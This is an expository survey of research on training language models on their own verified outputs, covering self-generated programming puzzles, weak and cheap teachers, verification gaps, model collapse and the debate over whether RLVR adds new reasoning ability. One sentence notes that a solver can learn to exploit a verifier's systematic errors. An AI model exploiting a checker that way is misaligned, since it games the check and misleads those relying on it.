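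Four models wrote and solved their own puzzles. They were Codex and three models from the open GPT-Neo family, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the internal weights that training adjusts). The task gate removed about half of the proposed puzzles. It rejected a puzzle if an integer from −10 to 100, one of 13 decimal numbers, one of eight short strings such as "cat" and "foo", or a list of up to three simple items solved it. It also rejected every puzzle whose answer was True or False, because a solver can try both.

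The same model then made 128 attempts at each surviving puzzle. If more than eight distinct solutions passed within the one-second limit, the researchers kept the eight shortest. They continued until they had a million verified pairs from each model. The GPT-Neo models needed two rounds because they at first produced so many invalid pairs. The researchers stopped the first round at 25,000 pairs, fine-tuned each model on its own pairs, and had the improved model generate the million. Codex generated its million in one round because outsiders could not fine-tune it at the time.

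Finally, the researchers trained each GPT-Neo model on each of the four sets for one pass through the data. The table gives the 2.7-billion-parameter model's pass@100 on the test puzzles, estimated from 256 attempts per puzzle. It also covers two other training sets: a small set of Codex's correct solutions to 95 of the human-written training puzzles, and a million Codex pairs that no interpreter had checked.

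| Training data | Pairs | Verified | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | – | 7.5% |
| Human-written puzzles, solved by Codex | 635 | Yes | 10.5% |
| From the 125M model | 1 million | Yes | 15.4% |
| From the 1.3B model | 1 million | Yes | 18.9% |
| From the 2.7B model itself | 1 million | Yes | 20.6% |
| From Codex | 1 million | No | 21.5% |
| From Codex | 1 million | Yes | 38.2% |

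The 125M model is about one-twentieth the size of the model it helped to train, yet its data raised the larger model's score from about 17 of the 228 test puzzles to about 35. Haluptzok and colleagues attribute this improvement to the interpreter, saying that the larger model learns from the smaller model's interactions with the interpreter.

Verification made a poor generator useful, but the choice of generator still mattered a great deal. Verified pairs from Codex were much better training data than verified pairs from any GPT-Neo model, and even unverified Codex pairs did better than the verified GPT-Neo pairs. The lead of the unverified Codex pairs over the 2.7B model's own data was only 0.9 points, or about two puzzles, which is close to a tie. Their lead over the 125M model's data was six points, or about 14 puzzles.

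For Codex, the table shows that unverified pairs raised the score by 14 points and verification added nearly 17 more. But verification changed the puzzles as well as the solutions, so some of those 17 points may come from better puzzles. It removed every puzzle that Codex never solved, whether impossible or only hard, and the remaining puzzles were shorter on average.

### How much was the filter, and how much the format

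There is no such comparison for the small models, because the researchers never trained on unverified output from a GPT-Neo model and the additional experiments in their appendix all use Codex data. The 2.7B model rose from 7.5% to 15.4% after training on pairs from a smaller GPT-Neo model. It may have improved by learning from correct solutions, or mainly by learning the format from a million examples.

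The other results only hint at whether the models improved by learning the format. The 635 verified solutions to human-written puzzles had the right format too, and they raised the score by three points, against eight for the 125M model's data. This suggests that seeing the format a few hundred times isn't enough, but the two sets also differed greatly in size, with about 74,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) in the small one and about 74 million in the large one. However, most of the gain came with the first 25,000 pairs, as one would expect if the models were picking up a format.

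Every test prompt contained the five worked examples, so the starting model was also shown the format. Even after eleven passes through the Codex data, the models did better with those examples than without them. The training text had the same layout as the prompt, including the examples, so removing them may simply have made the prompt unfamiliar. The result therefore doesn't clearly count against the format explanation, even though a model that had learned the format should no longer need the examples.

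A later experiment in mathematics includes the missing control. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher write one worked solution to each problem in a set of competition mathematics, then checked the final answers against the key. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student separately on three versions of this data. The student's average score on five benchmarks was 30.7% before training. It rose to 43.8% with only the wrong solutions, 45.6% with all the solutions, and 50.8% with only the correct ones.

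Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the filter. Training on wrong solutions alone produced 13 of the 20 points. The teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning and wrote long chains of reasoning, which the student had not yet learned to do. A solution can demonstrate that habit even if its arithmetic is wrong. Training on the filtered data added about five points compared with training on all the data, even though the student saw fewer examples.

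The filter made much more difference with a worse teacher. Before training, the same student scored 60.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 32.2%. Training on all of this teacher's solutions lowered the student's score to 52.0%, but training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%. When a 14-billion-parameter teacher trained a 32-billion-parameter student, the filter added only about one point to the five-benchmark average.

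By analogy, the filter probably accounted for much of the gain in the 125M puzzle model, which was a very weak solver. This is a guess, because mathematics with worked reasoning differs from short Python functions. The 1.5B teacher was also weak only in some respects. It trailed the untrained student on three of the five benchmarks but led on the other two, and their averages were almost identical (30.9% and 30.7%). Although much smaller than the student, it had already learned something the student lacked.

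### Variety, and the second round

In Haluptzok and colleagues' 2022 experiment, the second round used forty times as much data as the first but improved the results only slightly. They stopped there because of the cost and wrote that performance might have plateaued. Two rounds are too few to tell whether a third would have helped.

They did find that the larger models wrote more varied puzzles. To measure this, they used Codex to turn each puzzle into a list of 2,048 numbers, arranged so that similar puzzles get similar lists. They sorted the P3 puzzles into eight clusters and then assigned 10,000 puzzles from each model to the nearest cluster. If a fraction pᵢ of a model's puzzles falls into cluster i, the variety of the set is its entropy:

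$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

The maximum entropy for eight clusters is 3 bits, reached when all are equally full. The 125M model scored 2.28, the 1.3B model 2.45, the 2.7B model 2.60 and Codex 2.69. A score of 2.28 corresponds to about five equally common kinds of puzzle, and 2.69 to about six and a half. The 125M model put 40% of its puzzles into a single cluster. Only two of its 10,000 puzzles fell into the cluster around bracket-matching puzzles, compared with 43 of Codex's.

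Haluptzok and colleagues suggest that data from larger models may have helped more because it was more varied. Entropy, a measure of that variety, does rise in the same order as the trained model's scores. But between the 2.7B model's data and Codex's, entropy rises by only 0.09 bits while the score nearly doubles, so either entropy misses most of the relevant variety or something else about Codex's data mattered more.

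Variety in these puzzles can also come from problems the model memorized. In one of Codex's puzzles, the solver must count how many times a multiplication rule has to run before it produces a certain number, a small version of a problem that cryptographers rely on. The researchers could not find the exact code anywhere, but the puzzle was equivalent to one from a 2015 online programming contest.

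Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, offer an explanation for diminishing returns that reuses the formula at the start of this section. They held the questions and the teacher fixed and increased only the number of correct responses per question, from 1 to 32. Suppose that the data could teach the student many separate skills, and that any one response exposes a given skill with probability q. After r responses the skill is still missing with probability (1 − q)^r. Subtracting the average over all skills from the best performance that this source allows, P∞, gives

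$$P(r) = P_\infty - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^r\right] \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

A skill that appears in half of all responses has only a 6% chance of still being missing after four responses, while one that appears in 1% of responses has a 72% chance of still being missing after 32. The common skills are soon covered, leaving a long tail of rare ones. If the rates at which skills appear follow a power law, the average chance that a skill is still missing shrinks in proportion to r^(−α), where r is the number of responses and α depends on how thick the tail is. Each doubling of r then cuts this average by the same fraction but takes twice as many additional responses as the previous doubling.

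With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student, accuracy in mathematics rose from 29.3% with one response per question to 31.8% with two. It rose from 36.7% with 16 responses to 38.6% with 32. The second response added 2.5 points, while the last 16 added an average of about 0.12 points each. With a weaker teacher, accuracy levelled off sooner and at a lower value.

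Guo and colleagues also tested whether a fixed number of training examples should cover more questions or include more responses to each question. In physics, using all the available questions always worked better than using fewer questions with more responses to each. In mathematics, the two approaches worked about equally well when the number of examples was small, but using more questions worked better when it was large. For the same number of examples, the student learned more from additional responses to the original questions than from new questions the teacher had derived from them.

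That last result raises doubts about loops in which models write their own problems, but the two settings differ. Guo and colleagues had nearly two thousand questions in each subject to resample, whereas Haluptzok and colleagues had 155 puzzles, only 95 of them with verified solutions. Results also depend on how the proposer chooses its problems, which is the main focus of later proposer-solver systems.

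### A cheap generator or an expensive one

Each set of pairs in the 2022 experiment had the same size, which says nothing about what it cost to produce. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer with a fixed budget can take more samples from it. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared generators on that basis. Producing one token takes about 2P arithmetic operations for a model with P parameters. If solutions by both models have the same average length, equal computing cost means that

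$$S_{\text{cheap}} = \frac{P_{\text{expensive}}}{P_{\text{cheap}}}\; S_{\text{expensive}}$$

where S is the number of samples per problem. Their main pair was Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, two Google models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the smaller model got three attempts for each one by the larger.

On any one problem, three cheap attempts are more likely to include a success than one expensive attempt if (1 − p_c)³ is less than 1 − p_e, where p_c and p_e are the pass rates of the cheap and expensive models. If the expensive model succeeds 40% of the time, the cheap one needs a pass rate of about 16%. The threshold stays the same at larger budgets, because multiplying both numbers of attempts by ten raises both sides to the tenth power.

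On a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B solved 11% more of the problems than the larger model at a low budget, with three attempts per problem against the larger model's one. It also produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. At a high budget, with 30 attempts against 10, it solved 6% more of the problems and produced 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem.

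An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so it can accept solutions with bad reasoning, and the smaller model's accepted solutions contained more of it. One problem asks for the probability that three dice have a product of 180. This requires a 5 and two 6s, in any of three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. A model-written solution used 1, 3 and 6 instead, whose product is 18, counted three orders, and also arrived at 1/72. When the researchers read 50 accepted solutions from each model, they found that the rate of such cases was 7% higher for the smaller one. That is a difference of at most a few solutions out of 50, but automatic grading of 500 solutions by a Gemini model showed a similar trend.

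Bansal and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each set. Most strikingly, Gemma2-27B learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. Its score on the competition problems was higher by a relative 5.8% at the low budget and 4.3% at the high one. On GSM-8K, a set of easier word problems, the relative gains were only 1.2% and 1.5%. Models trained on the smaller model's solutions reached right answers by wrong reasoning no more often than the others, so the additional bad reasoning in those solutions did not seem to carry over.

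Both coverage and variety contributed. When the researchers kept only one correct solution per problem from the smaller model's data, all three models did worse, even though the data covered the same number of problems. They did worse still with data from a single attempt per problem, which covered fewer problems.

The smaller model's advantage disappears if the generators get the same number of attempts instead of the same budget. When each model produced one solution per problem, the larger model's data was better. Bansal and colleagues think developers had preferred strong generators because earlier comparisons matched the number of attempts.

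The benefit of extra attempts also depends on the verifier. Without the answer key to filter them, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models had wrong final answers, so extra attempts mostly added mistakes. The larger model's data was slightly better for training when all the solutions were kept, and also when a language model judged them instead of the answer key. There was more direct evidence from a second pair of generators, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. Two of the three student models did better when trained on five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem than on 35.

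With the answer key, the Gemini pair produced the largest gains in the paper, from 10.9% to 31.6% depending on the student. The researchers did not know the sizes of these models, so they matched them by price and took 35 solutions from Flash for every one from Pro. Prices reflect commercial decisions as well as computing costs, and one attempt per problem gives Pro little chance to solve all the problems it could. The result is useful to a customer with a fixed budget but is weaker evidence about how the models compare when given equal computation.

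Results for code were mixed. The training set had only 324 problems, and unit tests filtered the solutions. At the low budget, Gemma2-27B did about equally well whether it was trained on the smaller model's solutions or its own. At the high budget, the two generators solved about the same number of problems, and a separate 7-billion-parameter student did better when trained on the larger model's data. The case for smaller generators is therefore strongest in mathematics with an answer key. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed for checking. This is negligible for an answer matcher but could matter for a software project whose tests take minutes to run, since three times as many attempts need three times as many test runs.

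Extra attempts from a smaller model may be worth much less for answering questions than for producing training data. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, a 32-billion-parameter model got 65.3% of easy and medium problems right with a single attempt. A 7-billion-parameter model with four attempts cost slightly less and got 57.5%. It needed 16 attempts, at three and a half times the larger model's cost, to roughly match it. The smaller model's answer was whichever one it gave most often, so it was right only when the correct answer was also the most common, whereas a verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears just once.

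### Weak teachers without a complete answer key

Yuan and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both used answer keys prepared by people, but other work has tried to do without them. *SwS* (2025) describes a system that writes new problems in areas where the student is weak. A teacher that generally scores below the student supplies the reference answers, some of which are wrong. A filter discards problems on which the teacher and student consistently disagree, and the student still improved after training on the rest. An ordinary program checks answers against the key, but the key is only as reliable as the agreement between the two models.

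*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a learned filter to estimate when a weak teacher's answer deserves trust, and keeps only the trusted answers as training data. Each trained model became the teacher of the next, in a chain from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. On strategy games, the final model did better than both a model trained directly by the weakest teacher and one trained on the correct answers with the same budget. The second result is surprising, and it shows that weak-to-strong training does not always need a programmatic check. However, a learned filter can misjudge whether an answer is right, unlike an interpreter that checks the answer to a puzzle by running it.

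Where a program can check the answer, the main drawback is the computation used on attempts that fail. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) measured this with a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Drawing more attempts per problem and keeping those that passed the verifier improved the trained model. But even with eight attempts per problem, sampling and filtering performed worse than a method that corrects the model's attempts using information the model does not normally see, and it took 7.8 times as long.

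## What filtering adds to a model's own output

A model has nothing to learn from its own unfiltered answers. Suppose it gives answer A to some problem 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. A large sample of its output contains A and B in about those proportions, so the model already fits the sample as well as any model could, and training changes almost nothing. Training on a small sample does harm because the sample often leaves out rare answers. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from a sample of eight about two times in three, and a model trained on such a sample becomes less likely to give that answer.

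If a verifier accepts only answer B from a model's outputs, the training set contains only B. The model generated B, but the verifier supplied the information that B was the answer to keep.

### Conditioning on acceptance

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the solver gives answer y to problem x, and let v(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The pass rate p(x) is the total probability of the accepted answers. The answers that survive the filter then follow the distribution

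$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probability, where q is the distribution of the solver's answers given that the verifier accepts them. In the first section's toy example, the verifier accepted two of eight programs. If those eight attempts represent the solver's whole distribution, filtering raises the probability of each accepted program from 1/8 to 1/2 and reduces the probability of each of the six failures to zero.

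The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, gives the size of the change. Every accepted answer becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/p(x), so

$$D(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log_2\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Filtering changes the model's output distribution by 2 bits for the toy puzzle, which has a pass rate of 1/4, and by 6 bits for a problem that the solver gets right once in 64 tries. If r is any distribution that contains only accepted answers, then D(r‖π) = D(r‖q) + log₂(1/p), where π is the original distribution, q is the filtered one, and p is the pass rate. Since D(r‖q) is never negative, no such distribution is closer to the original than q.

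When a solver succeeds on one attempt in 64, the verifier's acceptance carries six bits of information, enough to identify which of 64 attempts to trust. A rejection carries only about 0.02 bits, because the verifier rejects 63 of every 64 attempts. If the solver always succeeds, an acceptance carries no information.

Filtering cannot add an answer that the solver never writes. It multiplies the probability of each rejected answer by 0 and of each accepted answer by 1/p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the solver's answer to problem x is accepted, so an answer that starts at zero stays there. If p(x) is zero, the filtered distribution q is undefined. Filtering also leaves the proportions among accepted answers unchanged. If an answer matcher accepts both a lucky guess and a sound derivation, and the guess is twice as common before filtering, it is still twice as common afterwards.

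However, the identity describes only one problem at a time, while training adjusts weights that the model uses for every problem. A solver that learns from one puzzle to subtract instead of add may then solve another puzzle that it had previously failed on every attempt. Without this kind of generalisation, filtering alone cannot take a model beyond the answers it already samples.

### What comes from outside the loop

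Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make the same distinction for the loop as a whole. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source. Let X stand for the truth about the task and Z_t for the model after round t. If the model trains only on its own unfiltered output, everything the next model contains about X has come through the current one, so

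$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. With an external signal S, such as a verifier's verdicts, the limit becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The added term is the information the signal provides about the task beyond what the model already contains. Li and colleagues call a loop "information-open" if it has a signal that provides such information and "information-closed" otherwise.

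In one reported closed loop, a judge model had to guess the criteria for a good answer and then apply them, and it was repeatedly trained on its own earlier judgments. Its acceptance rate fell every round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers it judged stayed the same. An interpreter cannot drift this way, because its rules do not change when the model does.

The second inequality gives only an upper bound, and a model may learn much less than the signal contains. Mutual information also ignores the computation needed to find an answer. A solver that knows the rules of Sudoku but usually fails can learn a lot from a checker, yet by this measure the checker adds nothing, because the rules already contain full information about the solution to every grid. The log(1/p) measure handles this case better because it depends on how often the solver succeeds.

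### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit of filtering in accuracy instead of bits. If J(f) is the average score of generator f, and f[w_g] is the same generator after reweighting its outputs by the scores of verifier g, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w_g])-J(f)$$

Suppose a generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share t of its right answers and a share u of its wrong ones. For that problem the gap is

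$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)u}-p$$

If 20% of a model's answers are right (p = 0.2) and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (u = 0.3), then 43% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 23 points over the unfiltered output. The gap is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. For a perfect verifier with k attempts per problem, the average gap is pass@k minus pass@1, if problems with no accepted answer count as failures.

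Song and colleagues used language models as verifiers, usually the same model that had written the answers, so their results show how much a loop may lose without a program to check the answers. They drew 128 answers per question from models of several families. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models got some answers right, but filtering left their accuracy unchanged or lowered it with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. For larger models, filtering raised accuracy when the more reliable methods were used. The gain, as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with the computation used in the model's original training.

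A short program can check a four-by-four Sudoku grid instantly and without error, but among the Qwen-2 models only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, gained from checking its own answers. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% of its attempts and gained nothing, though with a program as the verifier it would have gained accuracy on every grid it sometimes solved. The gain therefore depends on the generator and verifier together, and isn't guaranteed just because a task is easier to check than to solve in theory. When the researchers mixed models, the gain grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

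Repeating the process brought diminishing returns. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. Song and colleagues suspect that the verifiers rejected rare correct answers, which then disappeared from the training data. Learning the required answer format was a confound, and after one round it led two of the models to improve by more than the gap could account for.

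Filtering answers by a model's own verification should add little on factual questions, since a model that has not learned a fact can neither state it nor confirm it. On 3,610 trivia questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% correctly, and this filtering raised accuracy by less than one point for each.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a gap between recognition and recall does appear for facts, but only at certain levels of exposure. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. At first the models could neither state a fact nor recognise it. Then they began to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one, but still could not produce the right one. With more training both abilities usually levelled off and the gap closed,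 though one small model kept it throughout. Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because recall collapsed faster than recognition.

Models from OpenAI and Google showed the same three stages on real data. Recent stock-index prices, which many texts repeat, were mostly in the last stage, and older or less publicised events were in the earlier ones. Winning lottery numbers did not reach the last stage for any year.

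Davidson and colleagues mainly compare accuracy on yes-or-no questions with accuracy on open ones, while Song and colleagues measure the gain from filtering a model's own answers. A model can reject a planted mistake and still accept the mistake it would make itself, so higher accuracy on yes-or-no questions does not guarantee a gain from filtering. Being able to recognise the right answer also doesn't help with filtering if the model never writes it.

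### Model collapse, and how good the filter must be

Model collapse is the decline in performance when models train on model-written data. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested how well filtering prevents it. They trained a small model on 200,000 correct examples to find the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix (five numbers that characterise it), a task with a computable answer. The model was right, meaning within 1% of the true answer, about 20% of the time.

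The model often generated a correct answer without ranking it first. When the researchers kept the 50 most promising candidates for each matrix, a correct one was among them 60% of the time, but the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct only 19% of the time.

Feng and colleagues then used the model to label new matrices and trained fresh models on the results. A model trained on ten million unfiltered examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on, performed worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Unverified data did help in the 2022 puzzle experiment, but that data came from a stronger model.

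They also tried faulty verifiers that accepted every right answer along with a fixed share u of the wrong ones. They summarise a verifier's quality as

$$p_*=\frac{1}{1+u/t}$$

where t is again the share of right answers it accepts, here 1. No filtering gives 0.5, and a perfect filter gives 1. With ten million examples, the new model overtook its generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that still lets through about 54% of the wrong answers. At that setting only about a third of the training examples were right, but that was enough to improve on a generator that was right a fifth of the time.

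The formula comes from a theorem about a simpler case, a linear model that sorts points into two classes and has unlimited data. The trained model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate e is below the threshold p*, and gets everything wrong if e is above it. Right labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples exactly when e < p*, since this is the same condition as (1 − e)t > eu.

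Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, in line with the theorem, but an accuracy of 20% means an error rate of about 80%. At that error rate, a verifier could let through at most 25% of the wrong answers under the theorem. The eigenvalue model still worked with a much worse filter. One likely reason is that with two classes every mistake gives the same wrong answer, while wrong eigenvalues are scattered and many are close to correct.

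The faulty verifiers in this experiment also made mistakes at random. Li and colleagues argue that random errors tend to cancel out during training while systematic ones accumulate. The 54% figure therefore probably does not apply to a verifier that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, an error a solver can learn to exploit.

### When stricter checking does not help

A filter can also discard too much. Sheen and Zhou (2026) study this in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, using linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The model makes predictions for new inputs, adds random noise to each, and trains on the results that an exact verifier finds to be within a given tolerance of the true value.

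Suppose the model predicts 10, the truth is 12, and the verifier accepts answers within 1 of the truth. Without noise, the verifier always rejects this prediction, so the training set contains only inputs that the model already handles well. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the prediction, about 24% of the answers fall between 11 and 13. Their average is about 11.8, so training on them moves the prediction towards the truth. Like random sampling in a language model, the noise produces some answers that are better than the model's usual one, and the verifier keeps them.

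Sheen and Zhou prove that a moderate amount of noise can reduce the final error, while too much increases it. When a model updates all of its weights and the noise is large enough relative to its initial error, a tolerance of half the noise level can cut the inherited part of the squared error by a factor of about 16. With a tight enough tolerance, the initial error shrinks geometrically over repeated rounds.

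A tighter tolerance also leaves fewer examples. If the model updates only some of its weights, as many fine-tuning methods do to save compute, the error can fall and then rise again as the tolerance tightens. Linear regression differs greatly from a language model, and an accept-or-reject check on a program has no tolerance to adjust. But the advice to keep sampling varied applies to any filter, because if a solver always writes the same answer, filtering can't select a better one.

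### The boosting theorem

Filtering alone cannot help with problems on which every attempt fails. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya et al., 2025) shows how little outside help is needed to overcome this. Its method resembles boosting, which builds an accurate classifier from many poor ones by focusing each on the mistakes of the ones before. The outside help comes from a "weak labeller", which could be a person or another system. It answers whatever problems it receives, and at least a share β of its answers are right, though it need not indicate which ones.

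Each round has five steps:

1. The current model makes k attempts at every problem.
2. A quality check keeps a right answer for each problem that has one.
3. The weak labeller answers the problems on which all k attempts failed, and nobody checks its answers.
4. The verified answers enter the training set with a weight of 1 each. The labeller's answers share a total weight of α.
5. The developer retrains the model on everything collected so far.

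The labeller's wrong answers do not swamp its right ones, because the list of failed problems shrinks by at least a share β each round. The same total weight α is then spread over fewer answers, so each new answer weighs more than the labeller's earlier answers to the same problem. With β = 0.1, the weights of the earlier answers are at most 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, relative to the newest. All the answers together, including the newest, weigh at most 10 times as much as the newest, so a new right answer has at least a tenth of the weight. The retrained model therefore gives it at least 10% of the time, the next round of sampling produces it, and a verified copy enters the training set with a weight of 1, followed by more copies in later rounds.

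Their Theorem 6 states that the final model answers a randomly chosen problem from the set P correctly with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of rounds T and the number of attempts k satisfy

$$T\ge\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta}+\frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon}+1,\qquad k\ge\frac{2\ln T+\ln|P|}{\beta}$$

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. Suppose there are 10,000 problems, the labeller is right 10% of the time (β = 0.1), the target accuracy is 95% (ε = 0.05), and α = 0.05. The first condition gives 36.9 + 20 + 1, or 58 rounds. The second gives (8.12 + 9.21)/0.1, or 174 attempts per problem in each round. That is about 100 million attempts in total, for a guarantee that holds with a probability of about 98%. The number is this high because the sampling must almost never miss an answer that the model gives 10% of the time. With 174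 attempts, it misses one about once in 90 million cases.

The theorem assumes a perfect quality check. It also assumes that the learner reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly, however small the weights, which no real network does. Amin and colleagues note the strange consequence that α can be almost zero without weakening the guarantee. The labeller must also remain right 10% of the time, even when only the hardest problems are left. The guarantee covers only the problems in the set, so a model that memorised 10,000 answers would satisfy it.

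If a programmatic verifier can also check the labeller's answers, it is simpler to keep sending unsolved problems back to the labeller and save the correct answers. With β = 0.1, 29 rounds would cover 95% of the problems without training a model. Amin and colleagues reply that a real labeller would soon run out of problems it can solve without help from an improving model, and that automatic checkers often cannot handle answers written by people. The first reply is persuasive, but the second hardly applies to an interpreter, which can run a person's program as easily as a model's.

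The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python tasks (MBPP). The labeller was the original model with a fixed number of extra attempts per round, shared among the problems that still needed answers. In the version shown here, it returned every correct answer it found for a problem, or a random wrong one if it found none. The extra help amounted to more sampling on hard problems, with an answer key or tests to check the answers. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

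| Training data | GSM8K, test | MBPP, test | MBPP training problems, pass@1 | MBPP training problems, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 27.4% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| All of the model's answers | 15.3% | 19.4% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Only correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Correct answers and weak labels | 44.6% | 32.8% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

Training on its own unfiltered output made the model worse on both test sets, and filtering reversed this. On GSM8K, filtering alone matched one round of training on human-written solutions (36.9%), and adding weak labels for problems the model had failed raised accuracy by more than seven points. Part of that gain came from having more answers to train on, since accuracy still reached 42.0% when the labeller worked on random problems instead. On MBPP, the weak labels made almost no difference, perhaps because there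 were only 374 training problems.

### New ability, or the same ability more often

The last two columns of the table show that filtering nearly tripled the share of MBPP training problems that the model solved in one attempt, but the share it could solve within 32 attempts did not rise. The model became much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers have argued about this pattern since 2025.

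In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and problems with images. Both got the same number of attempts. The trained models were well ahead with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then passed them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts.

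Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' correct answers. The researchers read the reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same for code, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely. The trained model's solutions also don't seem to be new to the base model. On two competition problems, the base model assigned them about as high a probability as the answers it was most likely to write. That is a very small sample, but on a whole competition set, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved.

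Distillation, which trains a model on another model's reasoning, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the conditioning identity, because a stronger teacher's text can include solutions that the student would almost never write.

The identity cannot explain why the trained models solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Exact conditioning raises every nonzero pass rate to 1, so no solvable problem would be lost. The loss must come from training on small samples with shared weights. A model with a 2% pass rate on a problem fails eight times in a row 85% of the time, so training usually has no success to reinforce, while updates from other problems continue to change the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) analyses a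 simplified case in which a model settles on a wrong approach before ever sampling the rare right one. The analysis predicts that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model solves occasionally.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute the conclusion that RLVR teaches nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and its true pass rate is about 1/8, it is practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of answers. Most of the decline in their runs came late. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

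They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. This is weak evidence of new ability because, as with the repair tasks in *SWE-growth*, the base model might have solved some of the newly solvable problems with more attempts.

In a more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. By Yue and colleagues' own measure, this training extended what the model could solve. Because the rewards are +1 and −1, the model still learns to avoid the answers in a group of eight failures, whereas it would learn nothing from that group under the group-relative method in the first section. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*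 (2026) also attributes standard RLVR's limits to problems that never yield a correct attempt, and proposes a curriculum to address them.

Other researchers have looked for new ability inside the models, with conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features (patterns of activity that go with recognisable behaviours) that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and presents them as evidence that RLVR builds some behaviours from scratch. The more recent *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since they examine different parts of the model. Neither result establishes whether the base model could have found the same solutions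 with enough attempts.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve anything, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The practical question is whether training can make a hopelessly rare solution common. In principle, it could do so by making each step more reliable. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right half the time. It completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, often enough for a filter to find examples. If training on them raises its reliability to 95% per step, and the skill carries over to longer tasks, its chance of completing a forty-step task rises from about one in a trillion to 13%.

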